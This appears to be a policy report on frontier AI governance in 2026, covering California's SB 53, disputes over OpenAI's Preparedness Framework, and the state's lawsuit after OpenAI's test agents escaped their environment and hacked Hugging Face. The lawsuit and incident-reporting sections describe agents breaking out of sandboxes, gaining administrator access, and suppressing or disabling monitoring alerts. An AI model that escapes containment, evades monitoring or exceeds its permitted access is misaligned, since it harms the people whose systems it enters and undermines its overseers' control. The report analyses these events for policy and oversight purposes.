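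It has been harder to settle what the evaluators may publish. Amodei had promised that they could publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication as late as October 5. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Under one proposal, company staff would observe the evaluators at work, which could make employees less willing to talk to the evaluators.

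Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. That falls short of what Amodei promised. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major cuts. Those cuts could still matter, because details that show how dangerous a model is may also be trade secrets.

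OpenAI also dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. OpenAI disputed his account and said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with assessors. No embedded evaluator at either company is known to have published a finding yet.

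### What chemicals and nuclear power tried

Two older industries regulated themselves after disasters, with very different results. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later, the main US chemical trade association adopted Responsible Care, a program that had begun in Canada, to help the industry regain the public's trust. Members had to follow codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety, but they reported their own progress, and the program had no explicit penalties for members that fell behind.

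*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the members became cleaner. It used the toxic emissions that thousands of US chemical facilities had reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, weighted by toxicity. Because large plants emit more, it compared each one with what was typical for its size and line of business. The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than their peers, and they improved more slowly than the companies that stayed out.

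This doesn't prove that joining slowed them down, because companies chose whether to join, and the dirtiest ones had the most to gain from a better image. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for that choice and still estimated that members' plants emitted about 16 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the program. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

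The AI companies' voluntary commitments share the program's main weaknesses, which are self-reporting and the lack of a penalty. It is easier to notice when a frontier AI developer breaks a commitment, because there are far fewer of them than chemical companies. But King and Lenox could measure the program's failure only because the law required members and nonmembers to report the same kinds of emissions. Nobody has a comparable measure of catastrophic risk from AI.

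The nuclear industry did better. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and every company that runs a US power reactor belongs to it. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with those of other companies, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. The institute keeps its reports confidential, so the public can't check its work.

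It also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that can shut a reactor down. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how the institute criticized the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then told the utility's board that its recovery plans were inadequate, and the top executives soon left. The board had good reason to listen by then because it needed the commission's permission to restart the plant.

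Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in that it has few companies, and an accident at any one of them could bring strict rules on all of them. Embedded evaluators could also do some of the work of the institute's inspectors. However, an AI company that pauses might lose customers to a competitor. Most utilities in 1979 did not face this risk when they closed a reactor for repairs, because they had local monopolies.

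AI companies also need no federal license to train or release a frontier model. The federal government did make Anthropic switch off Fable 5 in June, but it had no inspections like the institute's to support the order.

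## California's SB 53: a company's own safety plan becomes law

California doesn't license frontier developers either, but since January 2026 it has been able to seek fines from developers that don't follow their own safety frameworks. That power comes from SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. SB 53 was the first state law on frontier AI safety, and advocates got it only after a much stronger bill failed.

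### The bill Newsom vetoed

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. In its final form, it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also lists yearly audits by independent assessors and a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents among SB 1047's requirements.

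SB 1047 would also have required companies to meet a standard they did not write, which was to take reasonable care that their models would not cause or enable a catastrophe. A court could have found a company's precautions inadequate even if the company had fully followed its own protocol. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) lists this new liability as one of three provisions that drew criticism, along with the shutdown requirement and a duty on cloud computing companies to check who their customers were.

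Encode, Economic Security California Action and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk supported it. After winning amendments, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Opponents argued that the bill would discourage open release because a developer can't switch off copies of a model whose weights it has published. Wiener limited the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control, but most opponents still didn't support the bill.

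Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them. He argued that the public might therefore feel protected while smaller models became just as dangerous. He called for rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities."

That reason doesn't fully explain the veto. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also starts at 10^26 operations and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the tech industry. The provisions missing from SB 53 fit that explanation better.

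### What advocates gave up

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise him. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), they proposed an approach called "trust but verify." Companies know the most about their own models, so the state would trust them to design their safety practices and publish the evidence. Public bodies would then check the companies' claims.

Wiener built SB 53 around the trusting half of that approach, with support from two of SB 1047's three sponsors.

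| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal standard | Reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Follow the company's own framework |
| Independent audits | Every year | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required before training | Not required |
| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

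SB 53 allows much smaller fines than SB 1047 would have. If a developer spent $500 million on the computing to train one model, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. Under SB 53, a court could fine the same developer at most $1 million per violation.

Advocates also lost some ways to verify compliance. SB 53 gives no agency a right to test a model or inspect a company. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update the definitions of who is covered, but in the final version the Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change them.

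SB 53 is stronger than the bill it replaced in one respect, though, because the attorney general can seek a fine when a developer violates its own framework, even if no one has been hurt. SB 1047, as amended before its final votes, allowed its large fines only when a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 also leaves other legal duties in place, so a victim can still sue a developer for negligence.

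### What the law requires

SB 53 imposes some duties on any company that has trained or started to train a frontier model, and several more on large developers. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Duty | Who has it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large developers | Review at least once a year |
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers | By the release of each new or substantially modified model |
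| Send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Always |

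The framework has to cover ten subjects. They include how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights. The framework must also address the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. However, the company only has to describe its approach to each subject, so it could comply with a weak approach as long as it follows what it described.

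A company can change its framework whenever it likes. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need the state's approval, and the new version can be weaker than the old one.

For most frontier developers, the transparency report is short. It gives the company's website and contact details, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outsiders were involved. A system card can serve as the report. The law exempts only models that a company shares mainly for development or evaluation, so if it had applied in March 2025, Google would have had trouble calling Gemini 2.5 Pro too experimental to need a report.

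SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents is narrower than it sounds. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm. For example, a developer has to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if it results in death or injury. The fourth kind requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Many serious near misses fit none of the four, and the attack on Hugging Face did not have to be reported.

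The deadline is also open to interpretation. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* points out that the law doesn't define "discover," the event the deadline is counted from. A company could argue that it discovered an incident when a monitoring system recorded it, when an engineer read the log two weeks later, or when its lawyers decided, after another week, that the incident qualified.

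Companies send incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also accepts them from the public. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the office will publish only anonymized totals each year, starting in 2027. Companies can remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they must explain the cuts and keep the full text for five years, so a prosecutor could still ask for it.

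Only the attorney general can sue for the fines, which depend on how serious the violation is. The penalty clause applies only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has to publish a report and disclose incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so.

### The first complaint

The first public allegation of a breach came five weeks after the law took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman wrote that it was the company's first model to hit "high" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) made a weaker claim. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking evaluations, and OpenAI treated it as High because it could not rule out that the model was that capable.

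OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for three kinds of protection when a model is rated High for cybersecurity: security against theft, safeguards against misuse by customers, and safeguards against misalignment. A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. If it is good at hacking, it might be able to disable the systems meant to monitor it.

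The Midas Project, which had earlier tracked the Seoul commitments, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards. The framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" and specifies that they are "for large-scale internal deployment." The requirement therefore applies to use by OpenAI's own staff, so any breach could have begun before the public release. The system card mentions monitoring of "all internal Codex usage," which suggests that the model was widely used inside the company, but the framework doesn't define "large-scale."

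OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when a model combines High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. It conceded in the system card that its wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in later versions. The phrase it relies on, "in conjunction with," appears in the framework's column describing the risk. The next column, which lists the safeguards, has no such condition.

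OpenAI's reading has some merit. The safeguards are meant to reduce the risk in the neighboring column, and a model that can't work alone for long is unlikely to sabotage a company. The framework also lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that a misaligned model would be safe. But those arguments belong in a safeguards report, which OpenAI's safety advisers review before deciding whether the protection is sufficient. On that view, a lack of autonomy is one way to meet the requirement, and OpenAI would still have had to show it.

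*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, read the documents and wrote that they did not look ambiguous to him. Well before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the version OpenAI published in April 2025, had also interpreted the framework his way. It notes that cybersecurity is "the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment" and mentions no second condition.

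Even if OpenAI's reading is right, OpenAI still had to know that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It admitted that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove its case, because an earlier, less capable model already led the world on measures of autonomous work. The system card also includes evidence of autonomy: the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still producing new results on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. That doesn't prove the model could run a whole attack alone. But when the evidence was uncertain, OpenAI assumed the worst about the model's hacking ability and did not do the same for its autonomy.

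OpenAI also said that its system for monitoring internal use reviews what a model has done only afterward, so it can't stop harm as it happens. OpenAI wrote that this falls short of what a safeguards report for internal risks would require. If a court accepted The Midas Project's reading, that statement would be useful evidence for the state.

### Why a complaint may lead nowhere

OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing AI safety laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. There is no known official action on the complaint. The state's November suit against OpenAI is about the Hugging Face attack and, according to the L.A. Times, is based on public nuisance and unfair business practices.

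A prosecutor would have had reasons to hesitate. The case depends on how to read a table that OpenAI wrote for its own use, and SB 53 doesn't specify whose reading prevails when a framework is unclear. When an insurance policy is ambiguous, courts usually side against the insurer that drafted it. Treating safety frameworks the same way would give companies a reason to write clearly, while deferring to the company's own explanation would make a vague framework a good defense.

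SB 53 makes an exception for a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The exception does not cover the separate duty to comply with the framework. OpenAI could therefore have broken the law even if it honestly misread its own rule, although a court might then set a lower fine.

If the note in the system card changed the framework, OpenAI had 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. If the note only explained what the framework had always meant, the original wording still applied, and a court could interpret it differently. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. The law would have let OpenAI add the words "only if the model also has long-range autonomy" in January and publish its reasons within 30 days, which would have left the complaint with little basis.

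Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is." A company can avoid a breach by promising less, but it has to publish any material change and give a reason, which exposes it to the kind of criticism Anthropic faced when it withdrew its promise to pause.

### A second framework and a second complaint

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices meet legal requirements, including those of SB 53. It kept the Preparedness Framework as its main approach to severe risks, and noted that this includes internal practices that go beyond the law's requirements. Separating the two could make the stricter promises in the Preparedness Framework harder to enforce. But they may still be enforceable, because SB 53 defines a framework as a company's documented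 protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Preparedness Framework arguably fits that definition.

The new document commits OpenAI to assess each new model for risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign a risk level from one to three in each category. In another complaint, in September, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had published none of these levels for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, which relays a Fortune report. OpenAI denied any breach. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra's cyber ability "Critical," the highest level.

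This allegation is much easier to check than the February one, because anyone can search a system card for a risk level. A missing level doesn't prove that OpenAI never assigned one. But SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of the assessments they make under their frameworks, and the results. OpenAI would therefore have to explain either why it left the levels out or, if it never assigned them, how it had complied with its framework.

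The gap may matter most for loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines this as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and includes a model evading its developer's controls. The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no separate rating for it. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July, between the releases of the GPT-5.6 preview and Astra. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework by August. The wording at issue in February may therefore soon be gone.

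### Start-ups and fifty sets of rules

Investors and trade groups have objected to SB 53. Some critics find its requirements too burdensome and fear they will slow innovation. The Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group, worried that the law would discourage people from founding AI companies in California. Andreessen Horowitz warned that if every state writes its own rules, start-ups won't have the staff to follow them all.

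The text of SB 53 largely addresses the complaint about start-ups. It covers only companies that have themselves used more than 10^26 operations, or plan to, so a start-up that adapts somebody else's frontier model with a little extra training is not covered. A start-up that trains its own frontier model doesn't need a framework until its revenue passes $500 million. The legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier." The extra work is also limited for the largest companies, because most had already published frameworks voluntarily.

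This choice could leave some dangerous models uncovered. If training becomes more efficient, a small company may be able to build one with fewer than 10^26 operations. Newsom made this objection to SB 1047. The legislature acknowledged the possibility and left it for future laws to address. The Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

The worry about a patchwork of state laws has more substance. When Newsom signed SB 53, a New York bill awaiting that state's governor's signature set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. It also defined large developers by their spending on computing instead of their revenue, so the two states could have covered different companies. A developer can comply with different deadlines by meeting the shortest, but it can't comply with two states that require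 incompatible safeguards.

SB 53 limits overlapping rules in two ways. It blocks California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It also allows the Office of Emergency Services to let companies meet the incident reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. Wiener told a conference in February 2026 that SB 53 would make a good national standard. He called it "absurd" for the federal government to pass no AI safety law while telling the states not to act.

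### Making the law work

In November 2026, thirteen researchers published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, with guidance on putting the law into practice. They argue that a state that regulates too early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits for proof may act only after the harm is done. They defend SB 53 because making companies disclose their methods and results produces evidence for better rules later. By this standard, the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint was a partial success even without a fine, because OpenAI had to explain publicly what its rule meant and how little it could measure.

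Singer, Ziosi and colleagues identify several decisions that will determine how much the law achieves, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail for frameworks, and the February dispute shows why that matters. A framework that specified what counts as large-scale internal use, and which test would establish autonomy, would have left much less to argue about.

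They also want the state to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure it learns of serious incidents, and they write that further work should follow SB 53. One of the thirteen, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had also helped lead the 2025 expert group, has since joined Anthropic. Another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI. All three moved after finishing their work on the guidance, but California will have trouble finding experts who know the industry well and have no prospect of working for it.

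Eight days later, Newsom released recommendations that would change the basic design of SB 53 by having the state, rather than each company, set the baseline standards. Companies would also have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, and prepare verified plans for shutting down their models, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These proposals bring back much of what advocates gave up after Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

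They also include a power to limit the use of AI to build its successors. Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan, explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state could cap the computing power a company devotes to such research. He thinks Congress is unlikely to override California's rules soon and sees a court challenge as the bigger risk.

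## California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI lost control of hundreds of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. The company was testing how well the agents could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep them inside a closed test environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

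Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the AI agents from July 9 to July 13, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents were active inside Hugging Face's systems for roughly two and a half days. The investigators think the agents were looking for solutions to the test OpenAI had set them. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed linked to tests of this kind.

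Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI, which says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, announced on July 21 that its own models were responsible.

### Why OpenAI did not have to report the attack

The state said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The table compares the attack with the law's four kinds of critical safety incident.

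| What SB 53 counts as a critical safety incident | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights, and this causes death or injury | No known death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk results in actual harm | Nowhere near 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but no one is known to have been hurt |
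| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behavior, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The Hugging Face attack fit that description, but it did far too little damage to qualify.

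The fourth kind comes closest. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but a model can escape a test environment without deceiving the people who run it. OpenAI could also argue that a hacking test is designed to produce such behavior, although the company wanted the agents to hack targets inside the environment. Even if OpenAI lost on both points, the escape would still have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer judges that first, because it decides whether to file a report.

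A later disclosure may fit the definition better. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The exception for tests might not apply, because the agents were already in use. The public can't find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 keeps such reports confidential.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, concluded that Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill. That bill counted an event as a safety incident if it increased the risk of harm, even if no one was injured. Such events included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of a developer's controls. The attack would probably have qualified, which would have required OpenAI to report it within 72 hours.

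In this case, the report would have gained the state little time because Hugging Face had already gone public. Wiener's broader definition would have mattered more for incidents that no victim noticed. California didn't learn how many of those there might be until after it began investigating OpenAI.

### What the state alleges

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). On November 16, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court. The state has not yet had to prove any of its allegations.

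The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

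The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reports that, according to the state, OpenAI had disclosed only 27 such incidents by the time of the suit. Bonta's office has called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", which sounds worse than what OpenAI allegedly admitted, because an agent can escape its developer's control without attacking anyone. The state also describes cases in which agents simply reached the internet during a test.

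The state also alleges that agents accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, and that they gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself. It cites other incidents at the software library RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia.

The state makes a new allegation about the September 20 escape, which preceded OpenAI's broadest pause. It alleges that OpenAI detected the agent's behavior within minutes, but that the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If the state can prove this, it will help the case for a court order, because OpenAI had already announced tighter security when the escape happened.

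Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the company allegedly answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state further accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

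### Unfair competition

The first claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which protects consumers as well as competitors. The law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and the state can win by proving any one of the three.

To prove fraud under this law, the state must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public. It does not have to prove intent to deceive or that a customer lost money. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, in environments strong enough to contain the models. NPR reports that OpenAI has since admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. This looks like the state's strongest argument, because a judge can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did.

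A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law. California alleges that OpenAI allowed its agents to enter other organizations' systems without authorization. This allegation may be harder to prove, because hacking laws usually apply to people who act knowingly, and OpenAI says no human directed the agents. To decide whether a practice is unfair, courts often weigh its harm against the business's reasons for it, a test much like the one for nuisance.

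The state is asking for a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as a violation, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted a violation for each of 100,000 customers who had seen a misleading statement, they would owe $500 million. The size of the penalty may depend more on how the court counts violations than on how badly OpenAI behaved.

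### Public nuisance

Nuisance law is much older and originally dealt with problems like blocked roads and foul water. A public nuisance harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state must show that OpenAI helped create a substantial and unreasonable danger of that kind. A danger is usually unreasonable if the harm outweighs the social value of the activity.

California governments have used this theory against makers of dangerous products before. In 2000, Santa Clara County sued companies that had made lead paint, and other local governments later joined. The courts held three companies responsible because they had promoted the paint for use in homes while knowing that it was dangerous. That reasoning helps explain why Bonta stresses what OpenAI knew about its models. The three paint companies settled for $305 million in 2019, 19 years after the county sued.

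The known damage at Hugging Face may be too limited to count as harm to a community. The state therefore also relies on the other incidents and on possible future harms, including attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks. OpenAI could reply that its agents have not carried out any such attacks and that a court should not find a present nuisance because of a disaster that might happen.

The judge would also have to decide how valuable OpenAI's testing was. Developers may have to remove some of a model's safeguards to see everything it can do, and many advocates want more tests of this kind. California argues that it objects only to unsafe testing, so the court should weigh the danger against the value of running the tests without a secure environment and proper monitoring. If the judge missed this distinction, the ruling could discourage testing that safety frameworks depend on.

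### OpenAI's answer

According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to.

The complaint about unequal treatment has some support. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their AI systems broke into places they shouldn't have, and California is not known to have sued either company over it. But Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. A prosecutor also doesn't have to sue every company at once.

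Being singled out is a weak legal defense by itself, but common industry practice can affect what a judge considers reasonable. According to Johnson, METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. OpenAI could therefore argue that its precautions were normal for the industry.

However, this argument could also hurt OpenAI, because if every leading developer knew before July that its agents might break out, OpenAI can't easily claim that the attack was unforeseeable. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", but the state points out that the company had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings were general and don't prove that OpenAI knew this test environment would fail. The alleged signs of earlier escapes would be better evidence, if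 the state can show that staff saw them.

OpenAI also says it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. These steps might persuade a judge that OpenAI no longer needs a court order to behave safely, but they don't address the allegation that it was careless before July.

### When a promise becomes evidence

The fraud argument can give a voluntary promise legal force. If a company tells customers it takes a precaution but doesn't, a prosecutor can present the promise as the deceptive statement and the company's own records as proof that it was false.

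Bonta had used a similar argument in May, when he sued the company formerly known as 23andMe over a data breach affecting nearly 7 million people. According to Bloomberg Government's *California Sues 23andMe Over 2023 Breach of Millions’ Data* (2026), the state alleges that the genetic testing company promoted its commitment to security while ignoring many warnings. The Florida Attorney General's Office has also combined claims of deceptive practices and public nuisance, in a suit against OpenAI over harm it attributes to ChatGPT.

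A promise's usefulness in court depends on its wording. "Constant oversight" describes something OpenAI either did or didn't do. Courts usually treat vague self-praise, such as a claim to be deeply committed to safety, as advertising that no reasonable customer would take as fact. Unlike SB 53, the Unfair Competition Law has no general exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

A company can protect itself by promising less, as it can under SB 53. Advocates can respond by asking for specific promises when the company could lose something by staying silent, such as in a sale to a large customer or a negotiation with an official. Bonta obtained security commitments from OpenAI in 2025 in exchange for accepting its restructuring. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a POLITICO report, calls that agreement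 binding. The title page of his complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, not the agreement, although he has sued the foundation whose safety committee the agreement preserved.

### Suing after the harm

Bonta sued under two existing laws that have no threshold for computing power, revenue or deaths, so he could use them against a developer of any size and over an incident that SB 53 does not cover. Other states have similar laws. In August, a coalition of attorneys general told OpenAI in a letter that it may have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

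California also wants a court order requiring OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If OpenAI disobeyed the order, the judge could hold it in contempt. The suit also gives the state another way to get the records it says OpenAI has withheld, because a judge can order a defendant to hand over documents and punish it for refusing.

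But the state went to court four months after the attack, and a final judgment could take years. The shutdown powers that Newsom's experts recommended two days after the filing would let officials act while a danger was still developing. A court order would bind only OpenAI, and other developers would have to guess what a court might expect of them. They would learn even less from a settlement in which OpenAI admitted nothing. The judge, who is unlikely to be an expert on AI, would also have to decide how secure a test environment must be when no law or accepted technical standard specifies it.

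No ruling or hearing is known so far, nor any formal response from OpenAI. Bonta defended the suit in his newsletter later that week, writing that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*.

The suit may also make developers more secretive, because California drew much of its case from OpenAI's own reports, including its disclosure that agents could disable monitoring. A developer that published less would have given the state less to use against it. The legislature could reduce this advantage by extending SB 53's reporting duty to escapes that injure no one, which every frontier developer would then have to report to the state.

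## Independent audits: Illinois, California and New York

California's suit against OpenAI depends partly on records that the state says the company has withheld. A yearly audit would let an outsider examine such records without a subpoena and before anyone is harmed. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require yearly audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California has passed laws that set standards for auditors but doesn't require companies to hire them, and New York relies on its attorney general.

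### What an auditor can check

An auditor checks whether a company kept its promises, while an evaluator measures what a model can do. Much of the evidence an auditor needs is in the company's files. Logs record when a test ran and on which version of the model, and messages between managers show who saw the result before the launch.

| What the auditor checks | Access the auditor needs | What the audit can miss |
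|---|---|---|
| Records, such as whether a test took place and who approved the result | Logs, version histories and internal messages | Records that the company left out or altered |
| Compliance with the company's framework | The same records, unredacted reports and interviews with staff | Dangers that the framework ignores or describes too vaguely |
| The model itself | The model, including versions without safeguards, and computing time | Behavior that the model shows only outside tests |

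An audit can include an evaluation, in which the auditor tests the model, but an auditor can learn a good deal without testing it. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, an auditor could have counted how many OpenAI employees were using the model and checked which safeguards against misalignment were running, neither of which The Midas Project could see. The auditor would still have had to decide what OpenAI's ambiguous rule meant.

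Evaluators already struggle to get enough access for their narrower task. METR had only "limited access" to information about OpenAI's o3 model when testing it, which made the results hard to interpret, according to eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*. An auditor who has to ask the company for each document faces the same problem, and may not know which documents to ask for.

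### Illinois requires a yearly audit

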